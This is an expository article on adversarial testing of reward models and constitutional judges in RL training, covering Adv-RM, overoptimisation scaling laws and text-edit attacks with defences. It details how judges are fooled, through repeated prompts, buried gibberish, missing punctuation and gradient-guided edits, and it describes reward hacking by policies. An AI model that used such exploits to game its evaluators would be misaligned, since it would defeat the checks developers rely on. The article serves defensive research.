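# Continual adversarial testing of reward models and AI constitutions during training

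## Reward models, constitutional judges and the testing loop

In continual adversarial testing, developers keep looking for responses that the training signal scores wrongly, and correct the signal as training continues. This happens during reinforcement learning, the stage at which a language model writes responses, each response is scored, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and whatever assigns the scores is called the judge.

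Judges come in several forms. A reward model is a separate neural network trained on people's choices between responses. A constitutional judge is a language model that grades responses against a written set of principles, the constitution. A rubric is a checklist for one task, and a language model acting as verifier marks which items a response meets. Each score is a substitute for quality, and some responses score far better than they deserve. Training tends to push the policy, the model being trained, toward those responses. Developers can repair the judge when that happens, but evidence that a judge withstands one kind of trick is often weak evidence that the resulting policy behaves better.

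### From preference pairs to a reward

The raw material of a reward model is comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks the better one. Call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. The reward model $R$ gives each response a number, and the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the difference between the numbers into a probability that the annotator prefers $y_w$:

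$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Fitting the model means making the annotators' actual choices probable. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the standard loss, averaged over the dataset $D$, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

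Suppose the winner scores 2.0 and the loser 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.82, and the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.82 \approx 0.20$. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The correction that training applies to the score difference is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is about four and a half times as large for the misjudged pair as for the correctly judged one.

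The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. More importantly, the loss constrains $R$ only through the pairs in the dataset. The reward model still scores responses unlike any the annotators compared, but those scores were never checked against human preferences during fitting.

The policy $\pi$ then trains on that number, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$:

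$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. A response that has become 20 times as probable contributes $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which lowers the reward by 0.3 points when $\beta = 0.1$. The starting model's responses resemble the ones annotators compared, so keeping the policy close to that model helps keep its responses similar to the reward model's training data.

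### Written principles and rubrics as rewards

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with 16 short principles. Their method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, has two stages. In the supervised stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers prompts that people or a language model wrote to elicit harmful content. It then criticises and rewrites each answer four times, using a new randomly drawn principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

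The reinforcement learning stage turns principles into a reward. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt. A separate feedback model then reads the conversation, one principle (for example, to choose what a wise, ethical and polite person would more likely say) and the two responses, presented as options A and B. The label is the pair of probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B", scaled to sum to one. A 70–30 split therefore counts as a weak preference, whereas a human annotator's click would count as a certain one. The researchers produced 182,831 such comparisons, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the combined data, and trained the policy on the reward model's scores.

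The constitution's text therefore affects the policy only indirectly, through the feedback model and then the reward model. The principle may be badly worded, the feedback model may misapply it, or the reward model may fit the feedback model's judgments poorly, and a faulty response looks the same in each case. Bai and colleagues found that policies trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to hostile prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive responses. This is an early example of revising a constitution in response to a training failure, but the evidence that it worked is the researchers' impression of the outputs, not a measured comparison. The principles were also narrow instructions for choosing between two responses, unlike the general constitution that Anthropic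 later wrote for its Claude models.

A rubric dispenses with the intermediate reward model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, each with a weight $w_j$. A verifier marks criterion $j$ as met ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward for response $y$ is the weighted fraction met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

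They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided. With one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one earns $2.2/2.9 \approx 0.76$. In a variant that did better overall in their tests, the verifier reads the whole rubric and gives one grade from 1 to 10. The itemised sum is easier to inspect because it shows which item earned the credit, and therefore which item to repair.

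### Why a fixed judge fails

If a judge's score equals true quality plus a random error, choosing the highest-scoring response out of many selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. Half of the apparent gain is real if quality and error are both normally distributed and vary equally. The error makes the gain smaller but does no harm, since a higher score still brings higher quality on average. Quality falls when strong optimisation pushes the policy out of distribution, to responses where the relation between score and quality no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model learns to reward length, and the policy's answers grow past the point where length helps. This can happen without any intent to exploit the judge, because the optimiser raises the probability of any response that scored high, including those that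 scored high by mistake.

Essentially no judge is immune to reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, only trivial cases meet this condition, such as a constant reward. Any useful judge therefore fails for some policy, so the practical question is whether training reaches that policy.

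The classic measurement is from 2022. Since human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The three OpenAI researchers fitted smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels, optimised against the small models, and followed both scores. The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, flattened and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves described the gold score well:

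$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of the drift penalty. Best-of-$n$ means drawing $n$ responses and keeping the one the judge scores highest. Its curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and everything after the peak is overoptimisation. Bigger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and a later, higher peak. More comparisons also helped, once there were about 2,000 of them. The drift penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model and acted much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could depend on their training settings. They also expected the curves to stop holding for policies that can actively manipulate the judge.

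The best current account adds the quantity of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theory the gain $\Delta$ in true reward that $M$ comparisons can support, within a drift budget of $K$ nats, obeys

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

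where $\sigma$ is now the spread of true quality among responses and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is 8.7, and a drift budget above 8.7 nats no longer raises the ceiling. Data help very slowly as well: between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range in their experiments, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only about 40 per cent. The measured peaks followed this form closely and ruled out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, though for the smallest reward models $\log M$ fitted about as well.

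Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy, so the law is untested in policy training, where it matters most. Their theory also assumes that pairs are picked without knowledge of the rewards, whereas an adversary picks pairs because the judge is wrong about them. The law therefore describes the slow improvement from ordinary data and does not show whether hard cases bring faster improvement, as they are supposed to.

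### The loop

The proposal to set an opponent against the reward function goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which includes "adversarial reward functions" among its remedies for reward hacking. Usually, a potentially powerful agent faces a static reward function that cannot respond to attempts to game it. The paper proposed making the reward function an agent too, which would look for scenarios that the system in training rates highly but a human rates low. This checking agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the one it checks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that better reward models can in principle solve such gaming, but described success in practice as "arguably one of the biggest open questions".

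In its present forms the idea is a loop of four steps.

1. Generate a hard case. A person, a search procedure or a trained model (the attacker) produces a prompt or a response on which the judge is likely to err.
2. Establish the correct label, that is, which response is really better, or whether the response really meets the criterion.
3. Repair the judge or the text. For a reward model this usually means adding the labelled pair to the data and refitting. For a constitution or a rubric it can mean rewriting a clause, or replacing the model that applies it.
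4. Decide whether to continue. Bukharin and colleagues, for instance, stopped after two rounds, when their attacker no longer succeeded.

A hard case helps only if its correct label comes from a source other than the judge. When an attacker finds a response with a surprisingly high score, the judge may have made a mistake or the response may be good, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. If the response is good, a fix that lowers its score makes the judge worse.

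People can supply labels, but Bukharin and colleagues cite the cost as a difficulty with the 2016 proposal, which they say its authors never implemented. They instead automatically label an ordinary response as better and the attacker's response as worse. This adds no labelling cost per case, but the label is wrong whenever the attacker's response is in fact the better one. Reference answers can also supply outside information. When Gunjal and colleagues gave the rubric-writing model reference answers, the resulting policy scored 35.9 per cent on a test set from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, compared with 32.0 per cent without them.

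In gold-judge experiments the label is correct by definition, so this step cannot fail, and the experiments make the loop look better than it is. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that labels can differ from what people actually want, and cited a robot hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Bai and colleagues describe a milder case, in which their earlier annotators, asked to choose the more harmless response, rewarded evasive answers and the assistant became evasive. Random mistakes matter less. In a run by Aouad and colleagues, about a third of the labels differed from the gold judge's ranking, and the growth with data kept roughly the same form. But annotators who are misled by the same surface feature as the judge err in the same direction every time, and more of their labels only reinforce the error. With constitutions, there is also no correct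 label when the text doesn't cover a case or two principles conflict, until someone decides what the text should require.

### Three schedules

A developer can run the loop once, on a single batch of hard cases, before policy training begins. This requires few resources and keeps the judge stable. *Concrete Problems* also includes a fixed, pretrained reward among its defences, because an agent cannot influence a reward that has stopped learning, but nobody can correct that reward afterwards. The batch also reflects the errors the judge made at the start, and the policy's behaviour will change during training.

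Developers can keep the judge current as the policy changes by working in rounds. They train for a while, collect and label new cases, refit the judge and resume training. Gao and colleagues calculated the expected gain from their own curve. If $k$ rounds with fresh reward models each cover a distance $d/k$, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than after a single run of the same total distance, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The researchers assumed, without testing, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. The calculation also uses ordinary fresh labels, so it does not cover a deliberate search for errors.

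In co-training, the judge and the attacker or policy update in alternation within a single run, so repairs arrive while the exploit is still new. The risk is that the two models come to share blind spots instead of removing them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this often happens when evaluators and policies adapt to each other. Labels from outside the pair are the obvious safeguard, but they are hard to obtain at every step.

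### Four levels of evidence

Claims that the loop works rest on measurements of very different value.

| Level of evidence | What researchers measure | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to the attack trained on | The same attacker's success rate against the repaired judge | Whether the judge learned anything beyond that attack |
| Resistance to unseen attacks | Success of attacks that played no part in the repair | Whether policy training finds yet other errors |
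| Accuracy on preference benchmarks | The share of fixed, labelled pairs in which the judge scores the better response higher | Whether the judge holds up on responses that optimisation produces |
| Quality of the policy trained on the repaired judge | Independent evaluation of the policy's responses | Whether the evaluator has errors of its own |

Benchmark accuracy is the most common of these measurements, but on its own it predicts policy quality poorly. In *R-Align* (2026), two language-model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had comparable scores on the usual benchmarks. Each then supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests. With RRM-32B, the policy's average across general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed.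 *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a developer's account, reports that scores on RewardBench, a public preference benchmark, tracked judge quality overall, but a higher score did not reliably give a better policy. The judge's susceptibility to hacking mattered more in that work. Responses grew longer under a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while their length stayed much more stable under a 72-billion-parameter one.

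Part of the reason is that a benchmark counts every wrong ranking equally, whereas in training some errors are harmless and a few are useful. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy measures that weight each error by its harm to training usually tracked the policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. For now, no test that takes less compute can replace training a policy on the repaired judge and examining the result.

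That examination also needs a judge other than the one that gave the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used a panel of three frontier models from different developers. When the training verifier was weak, the training score kept rising long after the panel's score had levelled off.

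## Training an attacker against a reward model and retraining on what it finds

Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a version of the loop that needs no human labels. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write bad responses that a chosen reward model scores highly. The researchers use these responses to train a new reward model, repeat the process once, and only then train the policy. Adv-RM therefore tests whether training on such responses improves a reward model, but it provides less evidence about whether a reward model needs further repair as the policy changes.

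### The attacker's reward

Since a high score alone doesn't reveal a mistake, Adv-RM consults another reward model. Call the reward model under attack the target, with score $R_1$, and the other one the checker, with score $R_2$. Both scores are on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bukharin and colleagues first considered rewarding the attacker for any disagreement between the two, as long as the target's score was high. But two reward models can both favour a response and differ only over how much. The researchers therefore reward a low score from the checker:

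$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\[2pt] R_1(x,y) - 25 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for the weight $\lambda$.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 10. A response that scores 1.2 with the target and −1.5 with the checker earns $1.2 + 15 = 16.2$. If the checker gives it 1.0 instead, it earns $1.2 - 10 = -8.8$. A response that scores only 0.1 with the target earns $0.1 - 25 = -24.9$, regardless of the checker's score. The penalty of 25 is meant to make every response below the threshold worse for the attacker than any response above it. With these numbers, this holds as long as the checker scores the response above the threshold under 2.5, which covers nearly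 all responses on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.

The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and writes four responses to each prompt. The training algorithm compares each response's reward with the average of the other three and makes those above that average more likely. If all four responses fall below the threshold, only the target's score makes their rewards differ, so the attacker learns to raise that score. Once some responses reach the threshold, a change in the checker's score counts ten times as much as the same change in the target's, and the attacker learns to write responses that the checker rejects.

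### From attacks to training pairs

Bukharin and colleagues collect the responses that the attacker writes throughout its training. They keep a response if the target's score exceeds the threshold and $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. If $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is normally distributed across ordinary responses, about one in 40 of them would meet the second condition by chance.

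Each surviving attack becomes the rejected response in a preference pair. The preferred response is an ordinary one to the same prompt, chosen from those the target reward model scored above average to avoid using a poor response. The target scored the attack higher than the ordinary response, and training on the pair pushes it to reverse that ranking. For example, if the target gave the ordinary response 0.5 and the attack 1.2, the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of 0.33 that the ordinary response is preferred, and the loss on the pair is 1.10.

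The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then attack the new model, add what they find to the enlarged dataset and train again. Because each retraining starts from scratch, the new model's remaining faults may differ from those of the model that the attacker explored.

### Disagreement as a label

Adv-RM's automatic label depends on the checker being right where the target is wrong. To examine this, Bukharin and colleagues set up a synthetic test with a large reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold judge. They used it to relabel HelpSteer2-Preference, a public set of comparisons, and trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels. The two models differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data.

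The disagreement between the two models was almost uncorrelated with the gold score on ordinary responses (−0.05). On the attacker's responses the correlation was −0.70, meaning that stronger disagreement tended to go with lower quality.

A likely reason is that ordinary responses resemble the training data, where both models have learned roughly the same thing. Their remaining differences are small, go in either direction and are due in large part to chance. In attacks, by contrast, the attacker has pushed the checker's score far down while keeping the target's up. The target's scores were similar for the two sets of responses, so most of the variation in disagreement among attacks must come from the checker. The correlation of −0.70 therefore mostly measures how well the checker's scores follow the gold judge's on strange responses, and it leaves about half of the variance in gold score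 unexplained.

The weak correlation on ordinary responses fits a 2022 finding by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving that collecting new comparisons where several reward models disagreed did no better than collecting them at random. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites this result. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding attacks but a poor basis for a penalty during policy training, where most responses are ordinary and the penalty would mostly add noise.

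### Errors that both reward models share

Disagreement between reward models can only expose errors they don't share. To measure how much reward models have in common, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in the random seed, fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, and repeated this at three sizes. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on data like their training data, but they diverged on the highest-scoring of many sampled responses, especially when they came from different pretrained copies. Reward models from the same copy tended to overrate the same responses. Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic pair differs only in the order of the fine-tuning data, so it is close to this least diverse arrangement.

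Even the diverse groups shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on the average score of five reward models from different pretrained copies, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with only about 8 per cent of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every model in the group rewarded these habits, so a search for disagreement would have missed them.

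Afrin and Shihab give this a simple mathematical form. Write each judge's score for a response as its true quality $q$, plus an error $c$ that all the judges share, plus an error $u_j$ that belongs to judge $j$ alone:

$$R_j = q + c + u_j.$$

If the true quality were higher by some amount and the shared error lower by the same amount, every score would be unchanged. So no calculation on the scores alone can separate the two, however many judges there are. Separating them requires an outside measurement of quality or an assumption that takes its place.

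Putting the same decomposition into the attacker's reward gives a stronger conclusion about Adv-RM:

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = -(\lambda - 1)(q + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2.$$

With $\lambda = 10$, a response that both models overrate by one point lowers the attacker's reward by nine points. The attacker cannot recognise errors that the models share, and it is also trained to avoid them. If both reward models give too much credit for long answers, training rewards Adv-RM's attacker for writing short ones. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss bad responses that all the reward models score highly.

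This matters beyond Adv-RM because ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to the survey of methods in *RewardUQ* (2026). In a small audit by Afrin and Shihab, averaging four judges reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks exactly like error shared by the other four. A checker from another developer, with different pretraining and preference data, should share fewer errors with the target, but only outside labels can establish how many fewer.

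### How often the attacks succeed

In the synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a strict success if the target scored it above the average ordinary response and the gold judge scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker wrote four responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the greatest disagreement. On prompts held out from the attacker's training, every response they kept met the strict standard, while attacks that swapped words for synonyms never did. A policy trained for three times the optimal length succeeded on 1.3 per cent of prompts, although one might expect it to find the same faults by accident. Most of its responses were decent answers with too much formatting.

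The full method succeeded 92.9 per cent of the time on the training prompts. Removing the final filter reduced the rate to 73.3 per cent, giving the two reward models equal weight reduced it to 16.4 per cent, and removing the threshold reduced it to zero. The way the reward is calculated suggests why the last two changes had such large effects. Without the threshold, a response that scores −1 with the target and −3 with the checker earns a reward of 29, so the attacker can earn a high reward by writing plainly bad text that fools neither model. With equal weights, a response that scores 3 with the target and 1 with the checker earns a reward of 2, even though both models rate it favourably.

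The researchers also attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced which response. Two language models judged pairs from 128 prompts, each pair in both orders, and an attack counted only if the judging model preferred the ordinary response both times.

| Target | Attacks that people confirmed | Confirmed by DeepSeek-R1 | Confirmed by Llama 405B |
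|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

For comparison, people confirmed 18 to 24 per cent of the responses from overtrained policies. The attacker found that simply repeating the prompt could earn a high score from the Skywork model. The 70-billion-parameter model rewarded some long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model rewarded text without punctuation.

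Llama 405B's 24 per cent is the outlier in the table. Sampling error does not explain it, since the standard errors on that row are about 4 to 5 points. The rule about both orders does not explain it either, because DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71 per cent under the same rule. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a language model acting as judge may itself be vulnerable to attack, and it could plausibly miss gibberish buried in a long, otherwise fluent text. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on Llama 405B to confirm hard cases would have discarded most of the useful ones against this target.

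For the two Nemotron models, people did not judge about a fifth of the attacks to be worse than the ordinary responses they were paired with. Adv-RM would still label all of those attacks as worse. The share of labels that are backwards is probably smaller than a fifth, because people could also mark two responses as similar. The paper shows that attacks work on these three large reward models, but the researchers did not retrain them. They tested retraining only on 8-billion-parameter reward models, where it helped.

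### Attacks seldom carry over

An attack on one of the large reward models mostly failed on the others. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Each reward model may therefore have its own faults, as the examples of repeated prompts and missing punctuation also suggest.

However, this result follows partly from how the researchers chose the checkers. When they attacked the Skywork model and the 340-billion-parameter model, they used the 70-billion-parameter model as the checker. They trained the attacker to find responses that this checker would score low, so those attacks were unlikely to fool it. Attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model also failed to transfer to the other two, which is better evidence because the checker in that case was an in-house reward model.

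In either case, attacks collected against last year's reward model will probably do little to test this year's, so each new reward model needs its own search. This doesn't establish that developers must keep searching while the reward model stays the same.

### What the repaired reward models do in policy training

Bukharin and colleagues also trained policies on the repaired reward models. In the synthetic setting, they ran each method with three random seeds and tracked the gold score. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's gold score peaked after about 50 steps and then declined. With Adv-RM, the score declined little and responses grew little in length, but the peak score was only slightly higher than with the ordinary reward model.

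For the more realistic test, they trained reward models on the original HelpSteer2 preferences. They evaluated the policies on 128 held-out prompts, with DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70-billion-parameter reward model as judges. The policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as it did under conventional training. Training was more stable than with any alternative they tried, including RRM, a strong competitor that adds responses to unrelated prompts to the comparisons.

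A developer who knows when to stop training can get nearly the same policy without Adv-RM for much less money. In practice, though, the decline shows up only on an independent evaluation, which may be slow, expensive or wrong. A reward model that stays reliable for longer makes the exact stopping point less important. On these results, the main benefit of Adv-RM is a margin for error in a long training run, and a developer who already stops early with good evaluations would gain little from it.

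The results call for some caution because no people judged the trained policies and the automated evaluators have known weaknesses. The 70-billion-parameter reward model supplies the gold score in one setting and serves as a judge in the other, but it is one of the three that Adv-RM had fooled. Llama 405B had missed most of the attacks on that reward model. A policy that developed the same faults as those attacks could therefore be rated better than it was. Agreement among three different judges makes this less likely, but they may share some errors.

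The overall RewardBench score rose only slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. Accuracy rose from 61.2 to 64.0 on difficult chat comparisons and from 89.4 to 90.7 on reasoning, fell from 97.2 to 96.1 on ordinary chat, and stayed about level on safety. Someone choosing between the two reward models on this benchmark would have missed a two- to threefold difference in how long training stayed useful.

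Adv-RM adds more computing time than labelling work. A conventional run took 224 hours on A100 graphics processors, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Adv-RM with two rounds took 672 hours, which covers one policy run, two attacker runs at 192 hours each and three reward-model trainings. Training a checker, which isn't included, would add at least another 32 hours. More than half of the total is spent searching for attacks, and each further round would add 224 hours, as much as a complete conventional run.

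Bukharin and colleagues posted the paper on 8 April 2025 and last revised it three days later. No independent group appears to have published a replication. The nearest support comes from *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which used other attacks and found that a language-model judge also preferred policies trained on adversarially trained reward models. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a trained attacker differently, setting a "Hacker" against an "Auditor".

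### A robust judge or an exhausted attacker

In the paper, the attacker no longer succeeded after two rounds, and further rounds added almost nothing to the policy's quality. Within a round, training on about 1,000 hard cases produced the best policy, and using more made it worse.

An Adv-RM attack can succeed only where the target and the checker disagree, so it can fail either because the target has stopped making mistakes or because it now makes the same mistakes as the checker. If a developer retrained the checker on the same hard cases, the two models would presumably become more alike, and attacks would stop succeeding even though the models still shared errors. The fall in success rate is also measured with the same attack used for retraining, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that current forms of adversarial training often fail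 to generalise from one attack to another.

An attacker can also stop finding new kinds of attack while the target still has faults. The reward in Adv-RM has no term for variety, so an attacker that has found one trick does best to repeat it. Experiments against chat models suggest how much variety can be lost. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a trained attacker wrote prompts to make a language model misbehave. Over 24 updates, a measure of how much its attacks for the same behaviour differed fell by 35 to 40 per cent in each of three runs, for example from 0.221 to 0.143, although between 17 and 34 per cent of the attacks in training still succeeded. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), rewarded the attacker only for success, again with nothing for diversity. The incentive to repeat a working trick is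 the same against a reward model, but the size of the effect may differ.

Adv-RM also misses failures on unreadable text, because its attacker writes more or less readable text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker whose output was not language, using only the target's score and no checker. A reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, scored nearly all of the resulting gibberish above answers written by GPT-5. Random gibberish scored very low, so the reward model did not score all nonsense highly. Zhang and colleagues did not attack a reward model that had been trained with Adv-RM, but their result shows that a reward model with high benchmark accuracy can still make gross errors on unreadable text.

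A judge only needs to be reliable on what the policy will actually write, even if a stronger attacker could break it. During training, the policy starts from a fluent model and the drift penalty keeps it near that model, so it may never write anything like the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found when they switched that penalty off. Adv-RM's attacker resembles the policy in some useful ways. It starts from the same model, trains on the same kind of prompts and uses the same algorithm.

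But the policy, unlike the attacker, is rewarded only for raising the target's score, whatever the checker's score. It will exploit errors the target and checker share, such as favoring excessive lists, while the attacker avoids them. So I would not have expected training on unpunctuated or garbled text to help much against ordinary reward hacking.

Retraining the reward models still helped. Policies trained on the repaired models lasted longer in training, and in the synthetic setting they also became less verbose, although the attacker's reward does not favour length.

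One explanation is that the reward model may learn from the hard cases to give low scores to any response unlike the starting model's writing, not just to the individual tricks, because in every added pair an ordinary response beats a strange one. That would slow many kinds of reward hacking at once, much as a drift penalty does. It would also penalize responses that are unusual because they are better, which could be why the best score improved so little. Bukharin and colleagues did not test this. Comparing the two reward models on human-labeled responses that are both unusual and excellent would help settle it.

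The limit of about 1,000 cases also has more than one possible explanation. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that their attacks are not varied enough, so the reward model overfits when trained on too many of them. Wrong labels could contribute too, since a larger batch contains more pairs in which the attack was not the worse response. The limit was found with this attacker and labelling method, in one synthetic setting with 8-billion-parameter reward models. More varied attacks or checked labels might change it a lot.

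Both rounds took place before policy training, with an attacker that started from the same model as the policy. An attacker that started from the policy several hundred steps into training might succeed again, even against a judge that had passed every earlier test.

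## Hard cases from text edits, guided decoding and corrupted reasoning steps

Adv-RM takes its labels from a second reward model, but labels can also come from the kind of edit made to a response, the language model that wrote the response, or a worked solution. Each of these sources requires the designer to know something in advance, and that knowledge determines which errors the search can find.

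### Edits that should never raise a score

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Manveer Singh Tamber, Hosna Oyarhoseini and Jimmy Lin of the University of Waterloo built a test that needs no new labels. They start from pairs of responses that people have already ranked and edit the rejected one. Edits such as adding typos don't make a bad answer good, so the attack succeeds if the edited response outscores the chosen one.

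The simplest attack inserts, deletes and swaps characters and words. HotFlip, a method from 2018, uses the reward model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens (words or word fragments) would raise the score most, so it needs access to the model's parameters. Another attack takes its replacements from a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, and the resulting text reads more naturally. All three search by trying 256 edited versions at each step and keeping the best 16, for up to 512 steps. A separate attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and succeeds if the score rises at all.

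The defence uses the same kinds of edit, one at a time. For each response $y$ in a training batch, Tamber and colleagues make an edited version $y'$ and add a squared hinge penalty to the ordinary preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + w\,\max\big(0,\; R(x,y') - R(x,y)\big)^2.$$

If the original scores 1.0 and the edited version 1.4, the penalty is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, and a weight of $w = 0.5$ adds 0.08 to the loss. An edited version that scores 1.8 adds 0.32, four times as much. One that scores 0.7 adds nothing, because the penalty applies only when the damaged text scores higher than the original.

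The researchers also perturbed embeddings, the vectors into which the model converts tokens. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), adds a small random shift to the vectors, then adjusts that shift one step in the direction that increases the loss. The model then has to rank the pair correctly despite the shift. The shifted vectors don't correspond to actual text, so the designer only has to choose how large the shift may be.

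The assumption that edits cannot improve a response becomes less reliable as edits accumulate. In one published example, the rejected response explains how to build a generator of racial slurs. After 195 swaps proposed by the masked language model, it ends with a warning that generating racist content is illegal. The first five steps remain harmful, so a refusal is still better, but some rise in score was arguably right. This problem affects the defence less than the tests, because the defence trains on single edits.

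### Which defences carry over

Tamber and colleagues tested 3-billion-parameter reward models on 100 prompts that every model ranked correctly before the attack. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded at medium training strength, followed in brackets by the average number of edits needed. A failed attack counts as 512 edits.

| Trained against | Character and word edits | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
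|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Shifted embeddings (PGD) | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

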